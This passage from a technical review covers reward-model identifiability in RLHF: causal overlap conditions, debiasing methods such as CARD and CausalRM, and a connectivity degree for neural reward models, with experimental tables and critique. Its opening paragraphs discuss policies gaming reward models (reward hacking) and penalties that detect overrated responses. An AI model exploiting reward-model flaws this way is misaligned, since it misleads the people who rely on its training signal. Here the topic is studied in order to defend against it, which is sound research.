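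The distance D is roughly proportional to the standard error of the estimated reward gap between a response and the average response, provided that the reward is linear in s, votes are close to even, and the compared responses are independent draws from the original model. Under these assumptions, the feature differences have covariance 2S, so the Fisher information per comparison is S/2 and the estimated gap has variance 2D²/n. Subtracting D from the reward is therefore a form of pessimism with v = μ, as Miao and colleagues show under similar assumptions.

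Their own experiments do not meet all these assumptions. They trained the original models on ShareGPT conversations but took the preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, so the compared responses were not sampled from those models. The two responses in a pair also share a prompt. Features that vary between prompts but not within pairs increase S, and can make a response look well covered when the comparisons provide little information about it.

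In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with a penalty on D won more often than they lost against policies trained on the same InfoRM reward with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%, depending on the language model being trained. On harmlessness prompts, the advantage was much smaller, with 30% to 33% won and 24% to 28% lost.

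The distance pattern did not hold in a standard reward model, where the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A large distance in a standard model's features is therefore weak evidence that a response is overrated. GPT-4's criteria also select responses that are unusual in obvious ways, such as extreme repetition. A fluent but false answer could receive too high a reward and still be close to the original responses.

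## Latent overlap and the causal account of 2025

Preference datasets rarely record whether an answer is true. A reward model is trained only on the text and the label, so it has to learn which features matter as well as their weights. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) asked when comparisons are enough to predict preferences between responses that combine such latent features in new ways. They took their conditions from causal inference, which estimates the effect of an intervention, often from data in which nobody controlled who received it.

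### Labels as outcomes of a treatment

In a drug trial, the treatment is the drug or the placebo, and the outcome is whether the patient recovers. Here the treatment is a prompt x with two responses y and y′, and the outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the labeller prefers y and 0 otherwise. Each labeller has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every pair they could have judged, but the dataset contains only the outcomes for pairs they did judge. The aim is to estimate the average over labellers, E[L(x; y, y′)], which is the probability that a labeller shown this pair would prefer y.

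Three assumptions are enough. Consistency means that the recorded label is the labeller's potential outcome for the pair they saw. Unconfoundedness means that the choice of pair is independent of the labeller's potential outcomes, so the people who judged a pair are representative. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of appearing in the data. Together they give

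E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The right-hand side is the average label among people who judged this pair. As before, the Bradley-Terry model converts this average into a reward difference and leaves the shift c(x) unknown.

Positivity is of little practical use for whole texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, while a typical dataset has tens of thousands of pairs, each labelled once. A language model that samples at random may give every text a tiny positive probability, which formally satisfies the condition, but the dataset will almost certainly not contain a given new pair, so there will be no labels to average for it.

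### From texts to latent features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with a short list of latent features. Some features, such as topic or type of task, depend only on the prompt. The others, such as length, style and factual correctness, depend on the response, alone or together with the prompt. Zˣ denotes the prompt features, and Z and Z′ denote the features of the two responses.

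Latent sufficiency means that these features determine the reward completely. Two responses with the same features, to prompts with the same features, then have the same reward, however different their wording. Latent positivity means that every combination of Zˣ, Z and Z′ has a non-zero probability of being compared. If consistency and unconfoundedness also hold,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Zˣ, Z, Z′],

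where the features on the right are those of the new pair. The label depends on the texts only through the rewards, and the rewards depend on them only through the features. To predict the preference between two unseen answers, we can therefore average the labels of old pairs with the same features.

Sufficiency is a strong assumption, because leaving out one relevant feature biases the weights of the others. In the earlier example, accuracy has weight 0.3, length has weight 0.1 and their differences have correlation 0.9. A model that includes only accuracy would estimate accuracy's weight at about 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39. More labels would make this estimate more precise without moving it towards 0.3. On pairs where the correlation is −0.9, the best weight for the same model would be 0.21.

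Latent positivity has to refer to probability density, because a continuous feature takes any exact value with probability zero. Two normally distributed features then satisfy the condition even at a correlation of 0.99, so it concerns identifiability and not precision. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise treat strong correlation as a problem of efficiency. One of their examples is that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, because complete answers usually need elaboration.

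### Different rewards need different amounts of overlap

Latent positivity is a much stronger condition than the spanning condition for linear rewards. In the earlier example, two comparisons were enough to identify an additive reward: P (neither accurate nor long) with Q (both), and R (only long) with S (only accurate). Latent positivity requires all six pairs of different answers to be possible.

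If accuracy is worth more in a long answer than in a short one, we need a third pair. Any three pairs that connect the four answers are enough to determine a separate score for each combination of features. We need all six pairs only if we estimate each preference directly from its own labels, without using the Bradley-Terry model to add up score differences.

The gap between these requirements grows quickly as features are added. With ten yes-or-no features, an additive reward needs 10 suitable pairs. A reward with an interaction between every two features needs 55, and one with a free score for each of the 1,024 combinations needs 1,023. Latent positivity would require all 523,776 pairs. Learning several reward functions at once also requires more varied comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses a condition requiring at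 least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences for k features, while the usual linear condition requires k.

Interactions with the prompt matter too. A prompt feature that adds the same amount to every response cancels, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely act so simply. In their example, the best level of conciseness is higher for summaries than for creative writing. For one type of task, let a response with conciseness z have reward β(z − γ)², where γ is the best level and β is negative. The reward gap between two responses is then

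β(z − z′)(z + z′ − 2γ).

Suppose labellers compare level 2 with level 4, and level 1 with level 5. Both pairs have z + z′ = 6, so they determine only the product β(6 − 2γ), and many combinations of β and γ fit equally well. Adding a comparison of 4 with 6 determines both. But these labels give no information about γ for another type of task, so each type needs its own varied pairs unless we assume that the types share some parameters.

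### The UltraFeedback experiment

To test what limited overlap does to a reward model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as

r = ¼ truthfulness + ¾ instruction-following,

and built four training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences in the two scores had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward model did not receive the scores. It was a small neural network on top of frozen Llama 3 8B embeddings, trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

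They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. In these reversed pairs the correlation was −0.8, regardless of the training correlation. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs. The second column uses their formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, so its values are only approximate for real scores.

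| Training correlation | Training pairs with opposite signs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is good evidence that overlap matters, because the training set size and the kind of test pair stayed the same. Ordinary test accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The correlation between the two scores across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the problem isn't confined to extreme cases.

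However, about half of the final gap already exists at zero correlation, so overlap can't explain all of it. Reversed pairs are harder because the two qualities favour different responses, which makes the reward gap about 40% smaller on average if the differences are independent and normal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also labelled ties at random. A response that is 3 points more truthful and 1 point worse at following instructions ties with its rival, so some reversed pairs have unpredictable labels.

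The paper's appendix shows that the other labels contain no noise, because the response with the higher reward always wins. A perfect reward model would therefore be right on every pair except the ties. Accuracy of 69% without any correlation suggests that the network did not extract truthfulness and instruction-following accurately from the embeddings. Noise-free labels also differ from what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the reward model had received the two scores directly, the data would have been separable and the best-fitting weights infinite, although their ratio would still have been well determined.

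Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss as statistical, since few pairs separate the two qualities and the estimated balance between them therefore varies more. With 15,000 pairs, that can't fully explain the loss. Suppose the two features were known, their differences had variance 1 and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error for the contrast between them would be below 0.1, while the true difference in reward is 0.5, so the two weights would be easy to estimate. A likelier difficulty is that the network also has to learn to identify the two qualities from thousands of numbers, and when the qualities nearly always agree, a general measure of quality predicts most of the labels.

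### When labellers write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness concerns who judges a pair, and it often fails when users judge answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and others 30%. If experts write 90% of the specialised prompts, the technical answer wins 75% of those comparisons. If only 10% of the population are experts, randomly assigned judges would choose it in 35% of the same comparisons, and collecting more labels from self-selected users would not correct the difference.

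Expertise is a confounder here, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If developers record it, they can estimate preferences separately for experts and others. But positivity then has to hold within each group, so each group must judge the whole range of prompts and responses.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment tests this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, people judged one set of prompts by helpfulness and a different set by harmlessness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so every pair had a label for each objective. With these labels, they built six training sets of 30,000 examples, varying how often the labeller's objective matched the type of prompt from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original arrangement).

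All three reward models take the objective as input, but not the prompt type. The base model adds the objective to the frozen embedding and passes both through one network. The multihead model first computes a representation of the text that doesn't depend on the objective, then applies a separate output network for each objective. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the objective from the representation, and trains the representation to make this prediction difficult. This is meant to remove information about the prompt type, which would otherwise serve as a proxy for the objective.

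The table shows accuracy on new examples, averaged over five runs. In mismatched examples, the objective differs from the one originally paired with the prompt.

| Objective matches prompt type in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
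| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When objective and prompt type always coincide in training, all three models score below 55% on mismatched examples, and the adversarial model does worst. No architecture can recover how someone focused on helpfulness would judge a harmful request if no such labels exist and they can't be inferred from the rest of the data. When 10% of training examples (about 3,000) are mismatched, the adversarial model reaches 58.9%. Most of its advantage over the base model therefore depends on having some overlap.

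Matched accuracy moves the other way and is highest, or close to it, at 100%. A developer who tested on data collected in the usual way would therefore see the best scores in the same setting where the model fails most on other data.

The adversarial training may also help for reasons unrelated to confounding, perhaps partly by reducing overfitting in general. At 50%, the prompt type carries no information about the objective, so there is no confounding to remove, yet the adversarial model is still 0.8 points better than the multihead one on mismatched examples. The setting is also favourable because the models are given each labeller's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually don't have this information, and suggest asking labellers for their reasons or inferring objectives from their history.

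### Sufficient but not necessary

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that their conditions are sufficient for identifying preferences but not necessary. As the example with only P–Q and R–S shows, a developer who finds that some combination of features never occurs can't conclude from this that the reward is unidentified. Whether it is identified depends on which interactions people's preferences contain, and the data may not include the pairs that would reveal those interactions.

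They also note that weaker conditions may be enough when data come from several environments, such as datasets with different prompts or annotators. Suppose length and accuracy always rise together in one dataset, while in another the longer answer is always less accurate. Only together do the datasets identify the two weights, provided that people in both value the features equally. Combining two datasets with the same correlation would not help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two small grid worlds with the same reward features. Their layouts allow different paths, and therefore different feature differences, so what an agent learns in one world transfers to the other, but not vice versa.

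The environments need to differ in the right directions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this for prediction in general, with features that are either stable or spurious, meaning that their relationship to the outcome varies between environments. In one version of its model, each environment shifts the average of the spurious features. The minimum eigenvalue of a matrix formed from the differences between these averages measures how well the environments expose the least exposed spurious direction, so a few diverse datasets can be more useful than many similar ones. With m environments, the matrix has at most m − 1 positive eigenvalues, so exposing ten spurious directions takes at least eleven environments.

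Other assumptions can reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that about log d environments are enough to identify d latent variables in its model, where each environment changes several variables at once. But even when the stable features are identifiable, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where an exhaustive search succeeds with a reasonable amount of data, but any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve a recovery problem they assume is hard. These are worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary preference data are this difficult.

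### Separating causal from spurious features

Several recent methods are designed to make a reward model depend only on the features that people value. Labels alone can't separate features that always vary together, so each method needs something in addition to them.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a measured stand-in for the unwanted feature, such as response length. Its method, CARD, learns a compressed, two-part representation of the text and trains the reward model on the part that is statistically independent of the stand-in. The paper proves that this part can be recovered if the stand-in affects the spurious features strongly enough. However, it defines every latent feature that depends on the stand-in as spurious. If accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy depends on length, and the method would discard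 it.

Ng and colleagues tested CARD on question-answering data in which they had planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred responses. As they varied how often the phrase appeared in the better answer, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second test, on product reviews where the topic predicted the sentiment, the lowest accuracy was 60% for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model. Random scores gave 49% in both tests. In each test, Ng and colleagues knew exactly what the unwanted feature was.

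A second theorem in the same paper needs no stand-in but requires several labellers with different biases. Each labeller's reward must be linear and depend on every truly valuable feature, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller's reward. The method keeps the features that the labellers' rewards share. If all the labellers favour long answers, it would treat length as a real value.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that does not require the unwanted features to be named. It splits the network's embedding into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. An adversarial network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training CausalRM removes the information that makes this prediction possible. Other terms in the loss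 limit how much information each part keeps and require the two together to reconstruct the embedding.

Under the 2025 theorem, the causal part is identifiable if the data come from environments that differ only in their spurious features, and if the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment and keeps everything needed to predict the reward. But the training loss doesn't use any environments. If length predicts the labels, the loss favours keeping length in the causal part, and the adversary penalises leaving it in the non-causal part. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method would work on a single preference dataset.

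CausalRM did better than its competitors in Yang and colleagues' tests. They added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the HH-RLHF training data, then tested on data where the phrase was unrelated to preference. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM. In a mathematics test, they replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one without changing the rest of the response. CausalRM gave the altered response a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model.

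The planted phrase doesn't test overlap in the sense used so far. If the phrase was added to each response independently, a Bradley-Terry model with enough data would correctly give it a weight of log 16, or 2.8, because it predicts the training labels. Better coverage of pairs with and without the phrase would only make the estimate of that weight more precise. CausalRM's resistance seems to come largely from its limits on information. Removing them reduced its accuracy in this test from 70.6% to 46.0%, whereas removing the adversary reduced it only to 67.3%. Compression can help when the unwanted feature is easy to discard, but it can't distinguish the features people would want to keep from those they wouldn't.

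Asking people for reasons adds information that the labels lack. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Every preference came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and blue in others, so size and colour were perfectly correlated within each task. The colours were swapped at test time.

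Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the reason into a direction in the robot model's feature space. It then trains the robot's features so that differences along this direction explain the preference and other differences contribute little. Because tasks with opposite colours share the same reason, only size can explain the preferences in all of them. A model trained on the same two tasks without reasons could in principle have used this contrast too, but it could also learn a different role for colour in each task. On the picking task with swapped colours, it ranked 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone and 82% for ReCouPLe. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe reached 78%.

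These reasons came from a program and were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive. People may also misreport what influenced them. For example, a labeller who says they chose an answer for its accuracy may have been swayed by its length.

Other methods create the missing contrasts by editing text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve or worsen one valued quality of an answer at a time, and adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, labelled as ties. This method needs a list of the valued qualities and an editor that can change one without changing the others. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) leaves the reward model as it is and suppresses internal features that become unusually active when someone rewords a response or adds a misleading phrase. Finding those features requires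 original and altered versions of the same responses, and the method assumes that the alterations don't change which response people prefer.

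## Measuring connectivity for neural reward models

The eigenvalues and weak directions described so far are defined for weights on fixed features. Developers often train the whole network, so the features also change during training, and no single covariance matrix of feature differences describes the data. Overlap is still necessary, but it must be measured on something other than the network's weights.

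### Why a network's weights are the wrong target

A network with one hidden unit can score a response by r = a·max(0, wz), where z is a positive measure of accuracy and a and w are positive weights. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is common in neural networks. Since wz is positive, r = awz, so the settings (a, w) = (0.5, 0.6), (1, 0.3) and (0.1, 3) all give the reward 0.3z. These settings score every response identically, so we cannot use votes to distinguish them, and we don't need to.

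The Fisher information reflects this redundancy. If δ is the difference in z between two responses, one comparison contributes

I = p(1 − p)δ² [[w², aw], [aw, a²]].

At a = 0.5 and w = 0.6, the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues 0.61 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (0.5, −0.6), which raises a and lowers w so that their product stays the same to first order. But 1,000 near-even votes on pairs whose differences in z have variance 1 would still estimate aw with a standard error of 0.063. The minimum eigenvalue here is zero however good the data are, whereas for a linear model with features that vary independently, a zero meant that the data lacked some contrast.

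Larger networks have many such redundancies. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function, so a layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works for any activation function, while continuous rescaling needs one like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Rescaling produces a continuous curve of equivalent solutions, so the Fisher information matrix is singular everywhere on that curve. The matrix can still be invertible at the separate solutions that reordering produces. Transformers also have continuous redundancies. According to *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), multiplying an attention layer's query weights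 by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves the attention scores unchanged.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give an example that doesn't depend on symmetry. Their network computes γ + δσ(α + βx), where δ is now a weight. If γ = ½ and δ = 0, the output is ½ for every α and β, so those two weights can't be identified. They also prove that this kind of model always captures part of a relationship between input and outcome if one exists, whereas smooth models with identifiable parameters can miss some relationships completely. Requiring identifiable weights could therefore make a model worse. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already concluded that deep networks cannot reasonably meet that requirement.

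### From weights to reward functions

It is more useful to ask whether the comparisons determine the function r(x, y) up to the harmless shift c(x). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat identifiability this way in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They characterise which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data from a given source, then ask whether the remaining ambiguity affects a given use, such as training a policy.

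Guarantees for neural reward models also concern functions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a network trained on fixed embeddings can learn the preference probabilities accurately. They convert errors in probability into errors in reward gaps by dividing by roughly p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. An error of 0.01 in p becomes an error of about 0.04 in the reward gap when p is 50%, but about 1 when p is 99%.

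However, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that a low prediction loss on the compared pairs does not by itself make the estimated reward approach the true one. They therefore assume a fixed list of possible responses whose comparison graph has a second eigenvalue above some constant. Their bound on the squared reward error is inversely proportional to that constant, as it was for fixed items.

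The bound shrinks slowly, as N^(−β/(d + 2β)) for N comparisons, d input dimensions and a reward of smoothness β. With 4,096 dimensions and β = 2, halving it would take 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much data. Real embeddings probably have a simpler structure than this worst case. The more basic difficulty is that a language model's responses don't come from a fixed list.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the fixed list by starting with a class of candidate reward functions, which can be neural networks. They keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is close to the best. This set replaces the region of plausible weights in the linear version of pessimism. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set, measured relative to a reference. Their guarantee uses a coverage coefficient that compares the data with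 the responses of a target policy, over the whole class of rewards. Finding the pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general.

### The connectivity degree

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure that applies to any class of reward functions. Let H be the class, P the distribution of compared pairs (ignoring which response won) and Q the distribution of prompts and responses in the test. For a reward f, write Δf = f(x, y) − f(x, y′). The connectivity degree is

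λ_conn = inf E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g),

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, is over all pairs of rewards f and g in H that differ on the test by more than a prompt shift.

The numerator measures how much f and g disagree on the compared pairs, as the average squared difference between the reward gap under f and the gap under g. If it is zero, f and g predict the same preference probability for every compared pair. The denominator measures how much they disagree on the test, as the variance of f − g across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A shift c(x) therefore contributes nothing to it. The connectivity degree is low when there are two candidate rewards that disagree little on the compared pairs but a lot on the test.

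In the earlier example where accuracy and length always differ by equal amounts, let f reward only accuracy and g only length. Both functions give the same reward differences in the training comparisons, so the numerator is zero, and the connectivity degree is zero if the test contains long inaccurate answers. As with the minimum eigenvalue, a small positive value means the reward is identified but may be imprecisely estimated. The connectivity degree doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't show whether the estimates diverge to infinity. Redundant weights don't affect it, since two weight settings that give the same function have f − g = 0 and don't enter the calculation.

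The connectivity degree depends on the class H as well as on the data. A larger class can lower the infimum but not raise it, because it offers more choices of f and g. A class that can score every response independently has a connectivity degree of zero on typical preference data, because the compared pairs are isolated from one another.

When the test consists of particular pairs, Pukdee and colleagues replace the denominator with the average of (Δf − Δg)² over those pairs. If each pair is two independent responses to the same prompt, this average is twice the variance, so the new ratio is half the old one.

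### Fixed items and linear rewards

For m items with free scores, the connectivity degree reduces to the eigenvalue that governed precision in a comparison graph. The difference between two sets of scores is another set of scores, v, which we can take to sum to zero. If L is the graph's Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons, the numerator is vᵀLv. When the test covers all items equally, the variance is vᵀv/m. The ratio is therefore m·vᵀLv/vᵀv, and its minimum over scores that sum to zero is

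λ_conn = mλ₂(L).

With ten items this gives 2.2 for the complete graph, 1.1 for the star and 0.11 for the path.

For linear rewards, the difference between two candidates is also linear. Write it as wᵀφ(x, y). The numerator is then wᵀΣ_P w, where Σ_P is the covariance of the training feature differences. If Σ_Q is the same matrix for the test pairs, then

λ_conn = min over w of (wᵀΣ_P w)/(wᵀΣ_Q w).

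Substituting u = Σ_Q^(1/2)w turns this into the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2)Σ_PΣ_Q^(−1/2), which is the smallest ratio of training variation to test variation across all directions. Like the prediction variance, this ratio does not depend on the features' units.

In the accuracy and length example, both differences have variance 1. If their correlation is 0.9 in training and zero in the test, the connectivity degree is 0.1, because the contrast between them has a tenth as much variance in training as in the test. If the correlations are swapped, the degree is 0.53, so training on uncorrelated features and testing on correlated ones is much safer than the reverse. If the correlation is 0.9 in both, the degree is 1. The contrast is still measured as poorly as in the first case, but this matters little because it also varies little in the test.

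In the UltraFeedback experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed to −0.8 fell as the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. If only those two qualities mattered and they varied equally, that rise would have cut the connectivity degree from 0.56 to 0.056.

Like the minimum eigenvalue, the connectivity degree depends only on the worst direction, so it can exaggerate the problem. For example, with 4,096 features, one dataset might have a ratio of 0.0001 in a single direction and 1 in all the others, while a second has a ratio of 0.0001 in every direction. Both have the same connectivity degree, but for near-even votes the average squared error on the test pairs would be about 2,900 times larger with the second dataset.

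### The error bound and the reward margin

Pukdee and colleagues use the connectivity degree to bound the error on test pairs. Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the one that fits n independent comparisons best. Suppose that r* belongs to H, that all rewards in H lie between −B and B, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then with probability at least 1 − α,

E_Q[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²] ≤ (C/(c_B λ_conn)) × [R_n + M_B √(log(2/α)/n)].

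C is a constant and M_B is log(1 + e^(2B)). R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward gaps in the class can match random labels on the n comparisons. A flexible class can match them well, so its R_n is large.

The proof first shows that r̂ has accurate reward gaps on the training pairs. Because rewards are bounded, the curvature of the logistic loss is at least c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), so a reward whose average loss is near the minimum must have gaps close to the true ones. The proof then uses the definition of λ_conn to show that r̂ and r* cannot disagree much on the test unless they also disagree in training. The largest possible increase in squared error from training to test is proportional to 1/λ_conn.

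Whether an error changes a ranking depends on the true gap, or margin. If r* puts one response 2 points above another, an error of 1 in the estimated gap leaves the order intact, while the same error could reverse a true gap of 0.5. For any threshold k, a wrong ranking therefore requires either a true gap below k or an error of at least k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of at least k is at most the average squared error divided by k². This gives

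accuracy ≥ P_Q(|Δr*| ≥ k) − (bound on squared error)/k²

for every k, so we can use whichever k gives the best guarantee.

Suppose the bound on the squared error is 0.04, 90% of test pairs have true gaps of at least 0.5, and 80% have gaps of at least 1. The guarantee is 90% − 16% = 74% at k = 0.5 and 80% − 4% = 76% at k = 1. If the connectivity degree falls to a quarter, the bound rises to 0.16 and the better of the two guarantees drops to 64%. Halving every true gap while keeping the original error bound also lowers the better guarantee to 64%.

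Margins affect the choice of a best response in a similar way. Luo and colleagues bound the reward lost by picking the top-scored response. When nothing limits how close the alternatives are, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. If the best response is clearly preferred for nearly every prompt, the bound is almost proportional to the squared error itself, so reducing that error a thousandfold cuts the bound by a factor of nearly a thousand instead of ten.

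### Synthetic experiments

To test these predictions, Pukdee and colleagues built a small problem with a known reward. The prompts and responses were drawn from the same sixteen random vectors of 128 numbers. A two-layer network with 32 hidden units turned each vector into 8 numbers, and the reward, which ranged from −1 to 1, was the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the prompt and the response. They trained networks of the same design on simulated comparisons and measured how often the learned reward ranked two responses correctly, weighting all pairs equally.

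They first changed the margins but kept the order by replacing the rewards for each prompt with equally spaced values, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, and the gain shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The gain was largest for the pairs whose rewards had originally been closest.

The second experiment varied which responses people would see. The rejected response came from a distribution proportional to exp(αr*), so a negative α favours bad responses ("easy negatives") and a positive α favours good ones ("hard negatives"). To keep the labels consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen response came from a distribution proportional to exp((α + 1)r*). The table shows some of the resulting connectivity degrees and how much the estimates varied across repeated calculations.

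| α for rejected responses | Exponent for chosen responses | Connectivity degree | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | −15 | 0.033 | 96% |
| −4 | −3 | 0.96 | 7% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.97 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.28 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 16 | 17 | 0.006 | 44% |

(By the definition above, equal coverage of all pairs would give 2.13, so these values appear to count each pair twice. That doesn't affect comparisons between them.)

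Connectivity is highest when chosen and rejected responses are skewed equally toward opposite ends of the quality scale. It collapses at both extremes of α because the comparisons then cover only one end of the scale. At α = −16, nearly all the chosen responses are bad as well, and at α = 16, nearly all the rejected ones are good as well. "Easy negatives" here therefore doesn't mean pairs of excellent and terrible answers, though a developer might read it that way.

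Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but some designs with high connectivity were also inaccurate. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case definition, since a low value means that some rewards in the class are hard to learn, and the true reward may not be one of them. Accuracy also depends on margins, which the connectivity degree does not measure.

The researchers searched for f and g by gradient descent, which can bias the estimates upward because any pair they found gives a ratio at or above the true infimum. Apart from sampling error, a low estimate is therefore trustworthy evidence of a gap in the data, while a high one may mean that the search missed a pair with a lower ratio. For α between −4 and 4, repeated searches agreed to within about 10%, but they could all have missed the same functions.

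In a third experiment, they multiplied the true reward by a factor and then chose the distribution of rejected responses that maximised connectivity. This raised connectivity for every factor, but it improved accuracy only when the factor was large, so that margins were wide and comparisons clustered on a few responses. When the factor was small, the margins were too narrow for better connectivity to help. The optimisation also used the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

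### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then calculated the connectivity degree for real data. They drew 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF (which both emphasise safety), SHP, and UltraFeedback (which covers general instructions). They trained a linear reward model on each sample, using frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives averages over five runs.

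| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity degree | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margin but beat both safety datasets by about four points, and its connectivity was at least 4.6 times higher than theirs. UltraFeedback did best, with a larger margin than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both margin and connectivity, and that connectivity explains differences in accuracy that margins alone do not.

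The results fit that account but are weak evidence for it. HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy was no better. If connectivity had nothing to do with accuracy, four datasets would still show at least this strong an association about 21% of the time. With two explanatory factors and four results, almost any order would have been easy to explain afterwards.

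The margins also come from the fitted models, while the theorem concerns margins under the true reward. The fitted margins are implausibly large. A margin of 10 implies a 99.995% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, but the models ranked only 74% to 82% of pairs correctly. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, the training labels may be separable or nearly so, and the size of the fitted margins would then depend mostly on regularization penalties or on when training stopped.

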